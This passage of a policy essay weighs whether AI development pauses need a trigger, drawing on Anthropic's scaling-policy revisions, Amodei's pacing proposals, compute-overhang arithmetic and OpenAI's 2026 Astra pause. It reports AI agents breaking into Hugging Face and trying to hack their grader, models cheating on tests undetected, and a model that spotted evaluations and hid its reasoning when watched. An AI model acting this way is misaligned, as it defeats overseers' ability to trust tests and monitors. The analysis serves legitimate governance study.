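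An outside auditor would reduce this pressure, since it would not lose money from a pause, but it would still need protection from manipulation. Alaga and Schuett point out that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and that companies that had fallen behind might want one to catch up. They propose open evaluation methods and channels for whistleblowers, although openness about methods makes it harder to keep tests secret.

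A company can also rewrite a trigger before it is met. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as grounds for stronger protections. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, saying that the original level of ability did not justify the stricter protections. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic clarified that this test is not met if progress merely holds steady, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and has found that point hard to define.

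Both changes may well be improvements. Karnofsky thinks the first version of most things is pretty bad, and a company that kept a poor threshold just to look consistent would waste effort on the wrong risks. Critics who replied to his post objected that a promise to pause isn't a commitment if the company can change it whenever it likes. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now put no value on any AI company's safety commitments.

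Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. The old policy always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic later broadened it to cover rivals about to reach a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they would rather it were honest about that. They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking the promise would have hurt its reputation.

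Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a record of their changes and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can tell whether a company is learning or backsliding. Anthropic publishes such a record and explained its February revision at length. The explanation helped people judge the decision, but it could not make the company keep a commitment it no longer wanted.

### The smallest fix that ends the pause

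A narrow condition for ending a pause can encourage developers to do only the work needed to meet it. In the test-tampering example, the company might have punished the model each time staff caught it cheating. The measured rate of cheating would probably have fallen, but partly because the model had learnt to cheat in ways staff missed. It could then have passed the restart test without the underlying fault being fixed. Engineers under pressure to resume training would have had little reason to look further, and nobody would have had any reason to work on an unrelated danger.

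Alaga and Schuett would make the threshold for restarting higher than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. In the example, the company might have to show that the model doesn't cheat at other kinds of task either. Anthropic now thinks lists of specific protections are too rigid for future models, and recommends that developers make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. A quick patch is less likely to meet that standard if someone independent judges the argument. If the company judges its own argument, the looser wording may make restarting easier. In the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett prefer, an auditor or regulator decides.

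Supporters can also reply that much of the benefit comes before any pause, because a company that knows it will have to stop if its models fail a test has a reason to invest in safety early. Anthropic, for example, built filters against weapons misuse to meet its own policy, and was able to release Claude Opus 4 without a halt.

That incentive depends on the company being able to do the work in time. Karnofsky concludes that such requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to have the next set of protections, against theft by governments, ready within about two years unless it paused, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own, and the company changed the policy before the trigger was met.

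## The case for continuing capabilities work

Supporters of a triggered pause would let capabilities work continue until something alarming happens. Others think companies do more for safety by not stopping at all. In the strong version of this view, safety research depends on ever better models, so a pause would deprive it of what it needs. Amodei holds a more moderate version, in which capabilities keep advancing but more slowly.

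### Does safety research need stronger models?

Another contributor to the 2023 debate that Alexander wrote about argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so researchers have to watch how a model behaves, try a correction and see whether it works. During a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which the critic thought developers could already align fairly well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but the critic didn't count that as misalignment, since a well-meaning person can be fooled too. On this view, researchers would soon run out of things to correct.

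The critic also doubted that anyone could stop capabilities research while continuing alignment research, because the two overlap so much. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, makes the model both better behaved and far more useful. During a pause, a regulator would have to decide which safety projects might also improve capabilities, and researchers might wait a long time for permission.

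As evidence, the critic pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which amounted to an unplanned pause for alignment researchers. They had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments with simple systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. The critic expected another pause to have the same effect, with researchers coming to accept plausible speculation as orthodoxy because nobody could test it.

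The history fits this explanation, but it fits others too. Few people worked on alignment in those years, and many of them chose theory over experiments with the systems they had. In the few years after 2020, models grew stronger, the field grew larger and its researchers turned to experiments, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The history of RLHF also counts against blaming weak models alone. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 in 2019. But nobody could know how well it would turn a large language model into an assistant until such a model existed. Weak models probably limited researchers' ability to test methods more than their ability to invent them.

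A pause today would also leave researchers with much better models to study than they had in 2019 or 2023. The critic's claim that little remained to fix was about GPT-4. Since then, more capable models have behaved badly in ways that GPT-4 never could have, including the break-in at Hugging Face. That partly vindicates the critic, because researchers could not have studied such behaviour if development had stopped in 2023, but it also means they now have plenty to work on. Anyone who opposes a pause today on the same grounds has to believe that researchers will learn something important from the next models that they can't learn from the present ones, and that this knowledge will be worth the danger of building them.

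Stronger models can be harder to study as well. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra in which the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. When told that someone was reading its reasoning, the model wrote much less of it down. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model can detect the test. So the trial and error the critic wanted to protect may become less reliable as models improve.

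The critic was also optimistic about continuing because engineers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve a score. The critic argued that a secret plan to harm people would do nothing for a model's score, so training would tend to remove it. This argument doesn't cover misbehaviour that raises the score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. If a model managed that during training, its score would rise and gradient descent would strengthen the habit.

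The critic also expected governments to adopt a pause that covered only some countries, which would lead the least careful researchers to move abroad or work remotely for companies there. When the pause ended, developers could use all the computing power and methods that had built up in the meantime, and this overhang might produce a sudden jump in capabilities. A worldwide pause would avoid some of these problems, but the critic opposed that too, because governments might need so much power to enforce it that they could create a permanent tyranny.

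### Amodei's slower frontier

Amodei shares the critic's starting point. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he was calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His view implies that safety research needs models above some threshold, and that current models have passed it. If so, extra time with these models can be worth more than getting the next one sooner.

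His other reasons for slowing down are about danger. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. He also worries about what the Hugging Face agents would have done with the same motives and more ability. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

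Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed uses as "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability, and more time to test and evaluate models. Operational excellence presumably means running training, testing and security without avoidable mistakes, such as the faulty RL tasks that Anthropic found in April. Alaga and Schuett had thought interpretability too slow for a halt, but an extra year or two would give it a better chance to help.

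Under Amodei's plan, companies would go on training and releasing models, but they would spend longer aligning and safeguarding each one, and outside evaluators working inside the company would confirm that they had. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research even while it delays pretraining its next model. Capabilities researchers would therefore have plenty to do during a slowdown. Whether safety research gained would depend on how many of them the company moved to it.

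In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. The benefits matter to him personally because, as he recalled in the September essay, his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Rodriguez replies to this kind of argument that people could keep using today's models during a halt, and that science and medicine are nowhere near making full use of them. That makes a halt less harmful, but some cures might need a stronger model and would come later.

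The belief that AI can be built safely is harder to assess. In a reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz says he can't find Amodei's reasons for holding it, or for thinking that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong and then stop. He thinks Amodei has to assume that competent operations and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is right, a year or two of careful work could fix most of the problems. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their research.

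Amodei has another reason for staying at the frontier, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He thinks a company that behaves responsibly and succeeds commercially can get its rivals to copy it. When people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but thinks the trade-off is bad. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

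Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. A treaty governments could verify might change Amodei's mind if he considers a pause "infeasible", but might not if he considers it "undesirable". The September essay leaves some room for the first reading. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely because compliance would be so difficult to verify.

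### Asking for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which employees of frontier AI companies asked for pacing tools, is about whether anyone could slow development if they wanted to. The signatories say that industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior people at Google DeepMind.

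Not all the signatories want to use the tools they asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time and that they must coordinate to do it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

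The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, when about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. People who hadn't signed may have disagreed or may not have seen the letter in time.

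In its proposals that summer, the AI Futures Project argued that time is more valuable at higher levels of capability, because stronger models can help with alignment and governance, and because going too fast is more dangerous then. This is a reason to continue for now and save the slowdown for later. But the group also saw a risk that, during the wait, the government might change its mind, or models might pass even more dangerous milestones before people agreed it was time to slow down. Its members disagreed about how good it would be to slow down aggressively right away, but they all wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately for practice.

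### How much of a lead is there to spend?

The argument that a rival will overtake anyone who stops depends on how far behind the rival is. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

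The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, which is longer than the present gap. Much of China's progress comes from American work. Its developers use methods that American researchers discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). With no new American models to learn from, they would have to do more of the research themselves. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at 13 to 14 months for a China that could not learn from American developers at all.

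These figures give a rough idea of how much the US could slow down without losing its lead. If the lead is six months and China would need twelve months to cover it, Chinese developers are moving at half the present American speed. Suppose also that a critical capability is a year away at full speed. At half speed, American companies would reach it in two years, which gives Amodei one of his extra years, and the lead would stay about the same. Getting a second extra year would mean going at a third of full speed for three years. American companies would then make twelve months of progress, measured at today's American pace, while Chinese companies made eighteen, and the six-month lead would be gone.

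The real numbers could easily be different. The same calculation puts Chinese developers at a third of American speed with a four-month lead, and at two-thirds with an eight-month lead. They would probably go faster than this if American companies were still releasing models for them to copy. But the AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion, that slowing down within the US alone can gain at most a year or so, which is at the bottom of the range Amodei asks for.

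He would gain time by slowing China down. According to The Indian Express, he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, and measures against theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

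Slowing down and pulling further ahead of China are more compatible than they sound, though a columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking the US to do both at once. If American companies build weaker models, Chinese companies have weaker models to distill and less to steal. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. If they race to build superhuman AI with their present security, China could have it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while rushing to improve security might therefore leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most.

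This reply works only if security improves, because a slower company with poor security still has its work stolen, only later. China might also respond by spending more on its own research, as the 2023 critic expected governments outside a pause to do. Mowshowitz is less worried than Amodei about losing the lead because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it. Catching up with a stationary frontier is certainly easier than extending it.

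The columnist cites a mathematical model of a race between two players, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the gap between the players, the prize for winning and the harm from losing control, they may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the follower races to catch up, as Amodei seems to expect. In the model, the follower stops racing if it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not if its chips are taken away. The columnist concludes that Amodei should have written more about sharing evidence of AI incidents with Beijing and less about export controls. A simple model can't show what China would do, but chip controls alone won't persuade Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous.

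### What Washington and Beijing said

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed Amodei's September proposal within two days, and Trump rejected it within three. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". In the race model, a bigger prize for winning makes an agreement less likely, and the prize Bessent described is about as large as one can be.

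China also criticized the proposal. Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", as Romero reports, and the Global Times attacked it as a way to keep China down. They had some grounds for this, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips.

Both governments have nevertheless done a little of what the columnist wanted. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports putting evaluators inside companies across the industry. Neither measure slows AI development, but the hotline could give Chinese officials direct evidence of accidents at American companies, which is closer to what the columnist had in mind.

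Some members of Congress think Amodei's proposals are too weak. After the November essay, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

### Pacing or business as usual?

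A company that is pacing still trains models, hires researchers and releases products, so outsiders may find it hard to tell pacing from ordinary development. A company can also get credit for pacing when its delays would have happened anyway, since every frontier developer spends some time testing its models.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed things Anthropic had done that looked more like racing, and Mowshowitz reproduced the list in October 2026. The company had set up a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and it was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research. It had also dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

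Amodei answered with his own list: Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and backed export controls. It had also filtered biology requests very aggressively, held back its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and clashed with the Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. They show that the company will give up money for safety or principle. But most of them have little to do with how fast it improves its models, and the closest, holding back Mythos, was a delay in release.

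The steps Amodei announced in November come closer, because they include the delay to pretraining and a two-week wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, so outsiders can't confirm that it moved. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to start. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models in early November. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

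Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide the missing check. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let them in, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to make such measures compulsory.

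Figures on how a company uses its compute would help settle whether it is pacing. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share going to capabilities research falls by more than two-thirds, a drop too large to mistake for business as usual. Anthropic has already published a partial breakdown for one week in July. If it published the same figures for the weeks since Amodei's first essay, outsiders could see whether its use of compute had changed.

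## What keeps advancing during a pause

Some critics expect a pause to stop the visible part of AI development while much of the work that makes models stronger continues. The strongest version of this claim is that the extra time would produce only capability gains unless a specific safety problem had prompted the pause.

Few people defend that version explicitly. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a post by a wary supporter of pausing, comes close. The commenter describes a pause as a slowdown "during which progress continues covertly with worse or non-existent oversight", and expects it to greatly increase the reward for finding more efficient ways to build AI. But the commenter is objecting to pauses in general and doesn't suggest that a trigger would help.

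In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky worried that badly designed regulation would depend on companies' honesty, that developers who took the risks seriously would drop out while others raced ahead, and that protective work would fall even further behind. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought a long, well-enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly if it also covered some kinds of computing hardware, but he called the effects of halting only large training runs in the West "more ambiguous". Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would harm alignment research and push capabilities research underground.

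The supporter of conditional pauses in that debate thought waiting for a trigger would help because the pause would come later, when AI was advancing more slowly. Rivals would then catch up less, and progress would jump less when the pause ended. So far, AI progress has sped up instead. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier.

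### Research on small experiments

If a pause stops only large training runs, researchers can still look for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. They can try many ideas on small models first. They can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it (giving it a short extra round of training) or connecting it to new tools.

When GPT-4 was the strongest model, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered whether halting larger ones would speed up algorithm research or slow it down. He thought it might slow down because:

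- researchers would have weaker AI assistants than if development had continued
- some discoveries might come only from doing many runs of GPT-4's size or larger and seeing what happens
- AI companies might make less money, and so have less to reinvest in research

He thought it might speed up because:

- large training runs may distract people from looking for better algorithms
- it would be cheaper to reach the frontier, so a wider range of researchers and companies would get there and compete mainly on algorithms

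On balance, Byrnes tentatively expected research to speed up. He saw AI assistants as useful in the way programming tools are. Someone who replied to him thought the assistants mattered more and leaned towards the opposite conclusion. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the assistants look much more important than Byrnes assumed. A pause today would stop them from improving, but researchers would still have far better ones than they had in 2023.

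Commenters on the post about misaligned incentives disagreed about whether a pause would make efficiency research a better investment. One asked why it would, since companies already pursue efficiency wherever it pays. It could even become a worse investment, because halving the cost of training saves more on a bigger run. But a company that can't start a bigger run has researchers and chips to spare, and efficiency research is an obvious use for them. Smaller companies that had given up on catching the leaders might also try again.

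By a rough calculation, algorithm research would have to go about 2.4 times as fast to cancel out the halt. Suppose the compute in the largest training run would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, roughly its recent pace, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, would then grow 13.5-fold a year. If a law froze the size of the largest run, effective compute would grow only threefold a year. Since ln 13.5 / ln 3 is about 2.4, a year of ordinary progress would then take 2.4 years, and a capability five years away would be about twelve years away.

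So even a narrow halt would slow capabilities by more than half if algorithm research kept its old pace. If the halt doubled that pace, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year, the same capability would arrive in just under six years. Algorithm research would have to go about 2.4 times as fast before the halt gained no time at all. That could happen, but Byrnes's reasons for expecting a speed-up don't make it seem likely. (If AI assistants speed up the research anyway, they would do so without a halt too, so that part of the speed-up doesn't count against it.)

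To stop progress from better algorithms, a halt has to cover algorithm research itself, as Karnofsky and Scher et al. both propose. A regulator could instead offset the research by lowering the limit on compute per training run about threefold each year. It could also keep testing the strongest models during the pause and tighten the rules if they kept improving. It would have to watch for companies that split one big run into several smaller ones or combined existing models to get around the limit. A cap on each company's total training compute would be harder to evade in these ways than a cap on each run.

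Even a cap on total compute would allow specialised models. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) suggests that spending a frontier model's entire training budget on biology could make a model 10 to 100 times more capable in that field. The paper presents this as a reason to think a pause would sacrifice less. But a developer might argue that training on AI research makes a model better at biology, include that training, and end up with a model that can build its own successor.

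### Data, cheaper inference and AI researchers

While training is halted, a company could have its best model attempt a million programming problems and save the solutions that pass automatic tests as training data for its successor. Even if all the company's chips had to serve outside customers, a contractor could buy access to the model, produce the data and sell it back. The company could also save records of what ordinary customers did with the model. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

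Those promises would need to last beyond the pause, because a company doesn't need the data until training resumes. The promises also wouldn't stop the company's engineers from writing new RL tasks by hand. Only a halt that covered preparing training data would stop that work, and the engineers would then be free to do other work.

Engineers would also keep finding ways to run models with less compute. If they halve the compute a model needs, the same chips can serve twice as many customers or run twice as many AI agents on research. Later RL training would need less compute too, because the model has to make many attempts at each task. A pause could ban efficiency research, but regulators would then have to stop companies from improving products they were still allowed to sell. Most pauses would probably allow this research.

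The AI agents themselves could matter more. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), a proposal for enforcing a pause, points out that each new model speeds up work on the next, even if the company uses it only internally. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. The longer governments wait to pause, the less work a cheater has left and the better the AI assistants available to help. This casts doubt on the idea that a trigger solves the problem, because a company that stops when its model becomes dangerous has a much stronger research assistant during the pause than one that stopped a year earlier.

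To close this route, a pause has to halt internal deployment, or at least the use of models for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old would help at first. But if no new models were finished during a pause, even the newest would reach that age within nine months, and the rule would no longer restrict anything.

Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter, at 14 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would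 be shorter if researchers kept working with the previous model during each wait. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research from the wait and decides for itself which projects qualify.

### More chips, and a jump at the end

Chipmakers can keep making chips while AI companies pause frontier development. If data centres keep installing those chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, both add to the overhang, the accumulation of unused advances that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

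The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. With the growth rates from the earlier calculation, the first large run after a one-year halt could use this much more effective compute than the last one before it:

| What stops for a year | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs only | 13.5-fold |
| Larger runs and algorithm research | 4.5-fold |
| Larger runs and growth in chips | 3-fold |
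| All three | None |

A year of ordinary development would also have produced a 13.5-fold increase, so the developer in this example ends up where it would have been without the pause, but gets there in one step. Safety researchers would not get to study the models in between, in which they might have noticed a new kind of misbehaviour while it was still minor. Developers could also end up further ahead than they would have been without a pause if it sped up algorithm research or made countries race harder afterwards.

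A pause that covers hardware and algorithms as well as training, like the one Karnofsky wanted, can avoid most of this. But halting hardware is expensive. One person who replied to his essay thought stopping it for more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and that the public would not accept the lost jobs and the fall in the stock market. Another thought the damage would depend on how the pause was designed. If governments also required chips that could report how people were using them, this person thought, the existing companies might keep their lead by developing those chips.

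If chip production stopped, companies would still have their existing chips. The AI Futures Project describes large amounts of compute that nobody is using to advance capabilities as "dry tinder", because progress could be extremely fast if an international agreement collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably a way for each country to destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. It considers this less important for a pause in one country, which would probably end before so much unused compute had built up. If companies used the freed compute for safety research during a pause, there would still be an overhang, because they could switch those chips back to training.

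### Staff who would rather keep building

A company can stop its training runs more easily than it can keep its researchers from working for someone else. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that this gives companies a strong incentive never to pause. If a company suddenly halted capabilities work, many people would have to change jobs and some would have little to do. They might quietly continue their research, or leave and help a rival move faster. The author thinks the backlash could be as large as in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

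Paying staff in company shares could make the backlash worse. If an engineer earns $300,000 a year and owns $2 million of the company's shares, and the shares fall by half because investors expect a long halt, the engineer loses more than three years' salary. One reader of the post suggested that companies pay more in money that would keep its value if capabilities work stopped, and another suggested buying back employees' shares. A short delay may not cost staff much. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its six-week delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Investors would probably react worse to an indefinite halt.

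The post recommends giving capabilities staff plenty of warning, other projects, or even several years of paid time off. Paid leave might be worth the expense if it kept them from joining a rival, but it wouldn't produce any safety research. The company would need to give them somewhere to do that research.

In a forum discussion of what AI companies should do to deserve support, one participant proposed that during a pause, a company should be able to spend more than half its compute on safety and move more than half its capabilities researchers to meaningful safety projects. Under this proposal, the remaining researchers should not continue capabilities research that stops short of training a frontier model, or leave to do the same work at a start-up.

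Raising safety to half of all compute would be a huge change for the invented lab, which gives it 5 percent. The increase would use 45 of the 50 percentage points that a full halt frees, leaving only 5 for extra customers. The participant thought that once companies were close to needing a pause, they should prepare by putting more than 10 percent of their effort into safety and planning for the pause every day. A sudden move from 2 percent to 50 percent would be chaotic and waste a lot of work. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in the July week it measured, so by that standard it still had some preparing to do.

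Another participant doubted that a frontier company was the right place for so much safety research, because its staff would have spent years trying to scale up models and might become extremely rich if scaling resumed. The participant thought the company should concentrate on maintaining the pause while outside researchers worked on equally strong models. The reply was that frontier staff have valuable skills and several months' more experience with the strongest models. Both points seem right, and they suggest that some of these people should work on safety elsewhere. In the short run, though, most of the useful models and chips would still be inside the companies.

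If one company pauses alone, little stops its staff from continuing the same work at a rival. A law that halted the work at every company in a country would prevent them from doing so there. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that would do something similar without a law. Researchers would agree to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months, provided that at least N employees from each frontier lab around the world had signed, so nobody would have to stop alone. Those who kept the pledge couldn't take the same work to a rival, but they could spend the time on holiday, and companies could hire people who hadn't signed.

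Some researchers might also join secret projects or move abroad. Antra expects somebody to defect from any regulation of AI training within three or four years. One commenter on the conversation said that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts. The commenter who called a pause a covert slowdown answered that work on better AI designs takes many megawatts and some billions of dollars, amounts small enough to conceal.

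One guess, from another reply, is that governments could track about a hundred times as much compute as would remain hidden. If so, and if algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, hidden projects would need a little over four years to match what the tracked chips could do at the start of the pause (ln 100 / ln 3 is about 4.2). They would need longer if they had fewer good researchers or had to work out the better algorithms by themselves. This supports the worry about a very long pause more than the claim that a short one achieves nothing. To delay hidden projects further, governments would have to find hidden chips, restrict the research and bring in other countries.

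### Is the missing trigger to blame?

If a pause allows engineers to write RL tasks, they can do so whether or not a danger sign triggered it. A general pause can therefore stop more capabilities work than a triggered one, and move more people to safety work, if it has a broader scope and a better exit condition.

Suppose the US government orders every frontier developer to pause development on 1 March, although nothing alarming has happened. Developers must stop pretraining, RL, algorithm research, preparing training data, and using models for any of this. Data centres may not add AI chips. Companies can keep serving customers and doing safety research. To restart, a company has to let outside evaluators plant 100 sabotage attempts in the work of its AI agents, and its monitoring has to catch at least 95. The company also has to prevent the evaluators from stealing its model weights when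 they try.

The invented lab would now have good reason to move people into safety work, because that would be its quickest way back to training. Engineers who used to run training could build the monitoring, because they know the systems it has to watch. Security staff could look for ways someone might steal the weights, so that the lab finds them before the evaluators do. Alignment researchers could use some of the freed chips to study how agents conceal sabotage. Some capabilities researchers would still be poorly suited to this work, and the lab might do little beyond what the tests required.

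Suppose a company has promised to stop training any model that breaks out of its test environment. A model does so, and the company halts that model's training for six weeks. Five engineers find the hole and close it in two days. Everyone else keeps preparing data, testing algorithms on small models, or supervising an older model that runs experiments overnight. The pause has a clear trigger, but it produces only ten person-days of safety work, and the company resumes training with better data and methods for building a stronger model.

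In these examples, the missing trigger matters less than what the pause covers and what ends it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says policies like Anthropic's were originally meant in part to create "forcing functions" that would make companies hurry to finish their protections. The pressure comes from having to meet a requirement, which a general pause can also impose. Anthropic's six-week delay, which had no specific trigger, fits this explanation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

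A trigger helps in two ways. Researchers who have seen a model do something dangerous are probably more willing to stop and less likely to leave for a rival. Staff also have a specific fault to work on. In a discussion of the post on employee incentives, one person suggested preparing a "pause role" for everyone, but acknowledged that the right roles would depend on what caused the pause. Governments planning a general pause can partly solve this problem by publishing the condition for ending it in advance, so that companies know what to prepare for.

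The claim is more defensible as a prediction about politics. Without an alarming event, governments may be willing to halt only the largest training runs, and only for a fixed time, because that is easier to agree on than restricting chips and research. The 2023 open letter proposed something close to this, a six-month pause that companies could have spent preparing their next runs.

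## Two pauses of 2026 compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted part of their frontier development in the second half of 2026. OpenAI stopped in the summer, after its agents had attacked another company and a new model had produced worrying test results. Anthropic postponed a large training run in the autumn and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The two cases are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a pause needs a trigger to do any good, although they also differ in many other ways.

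### OpenAI's summer

The first trigger was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. OpenAI immediately cut back on running frontier models in its research clusters. It says it soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

The second trigger was Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. After several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", and announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on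 a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter security standard. It still meant to release the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed "a little longer to do this safely" but "hopefully not too long", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

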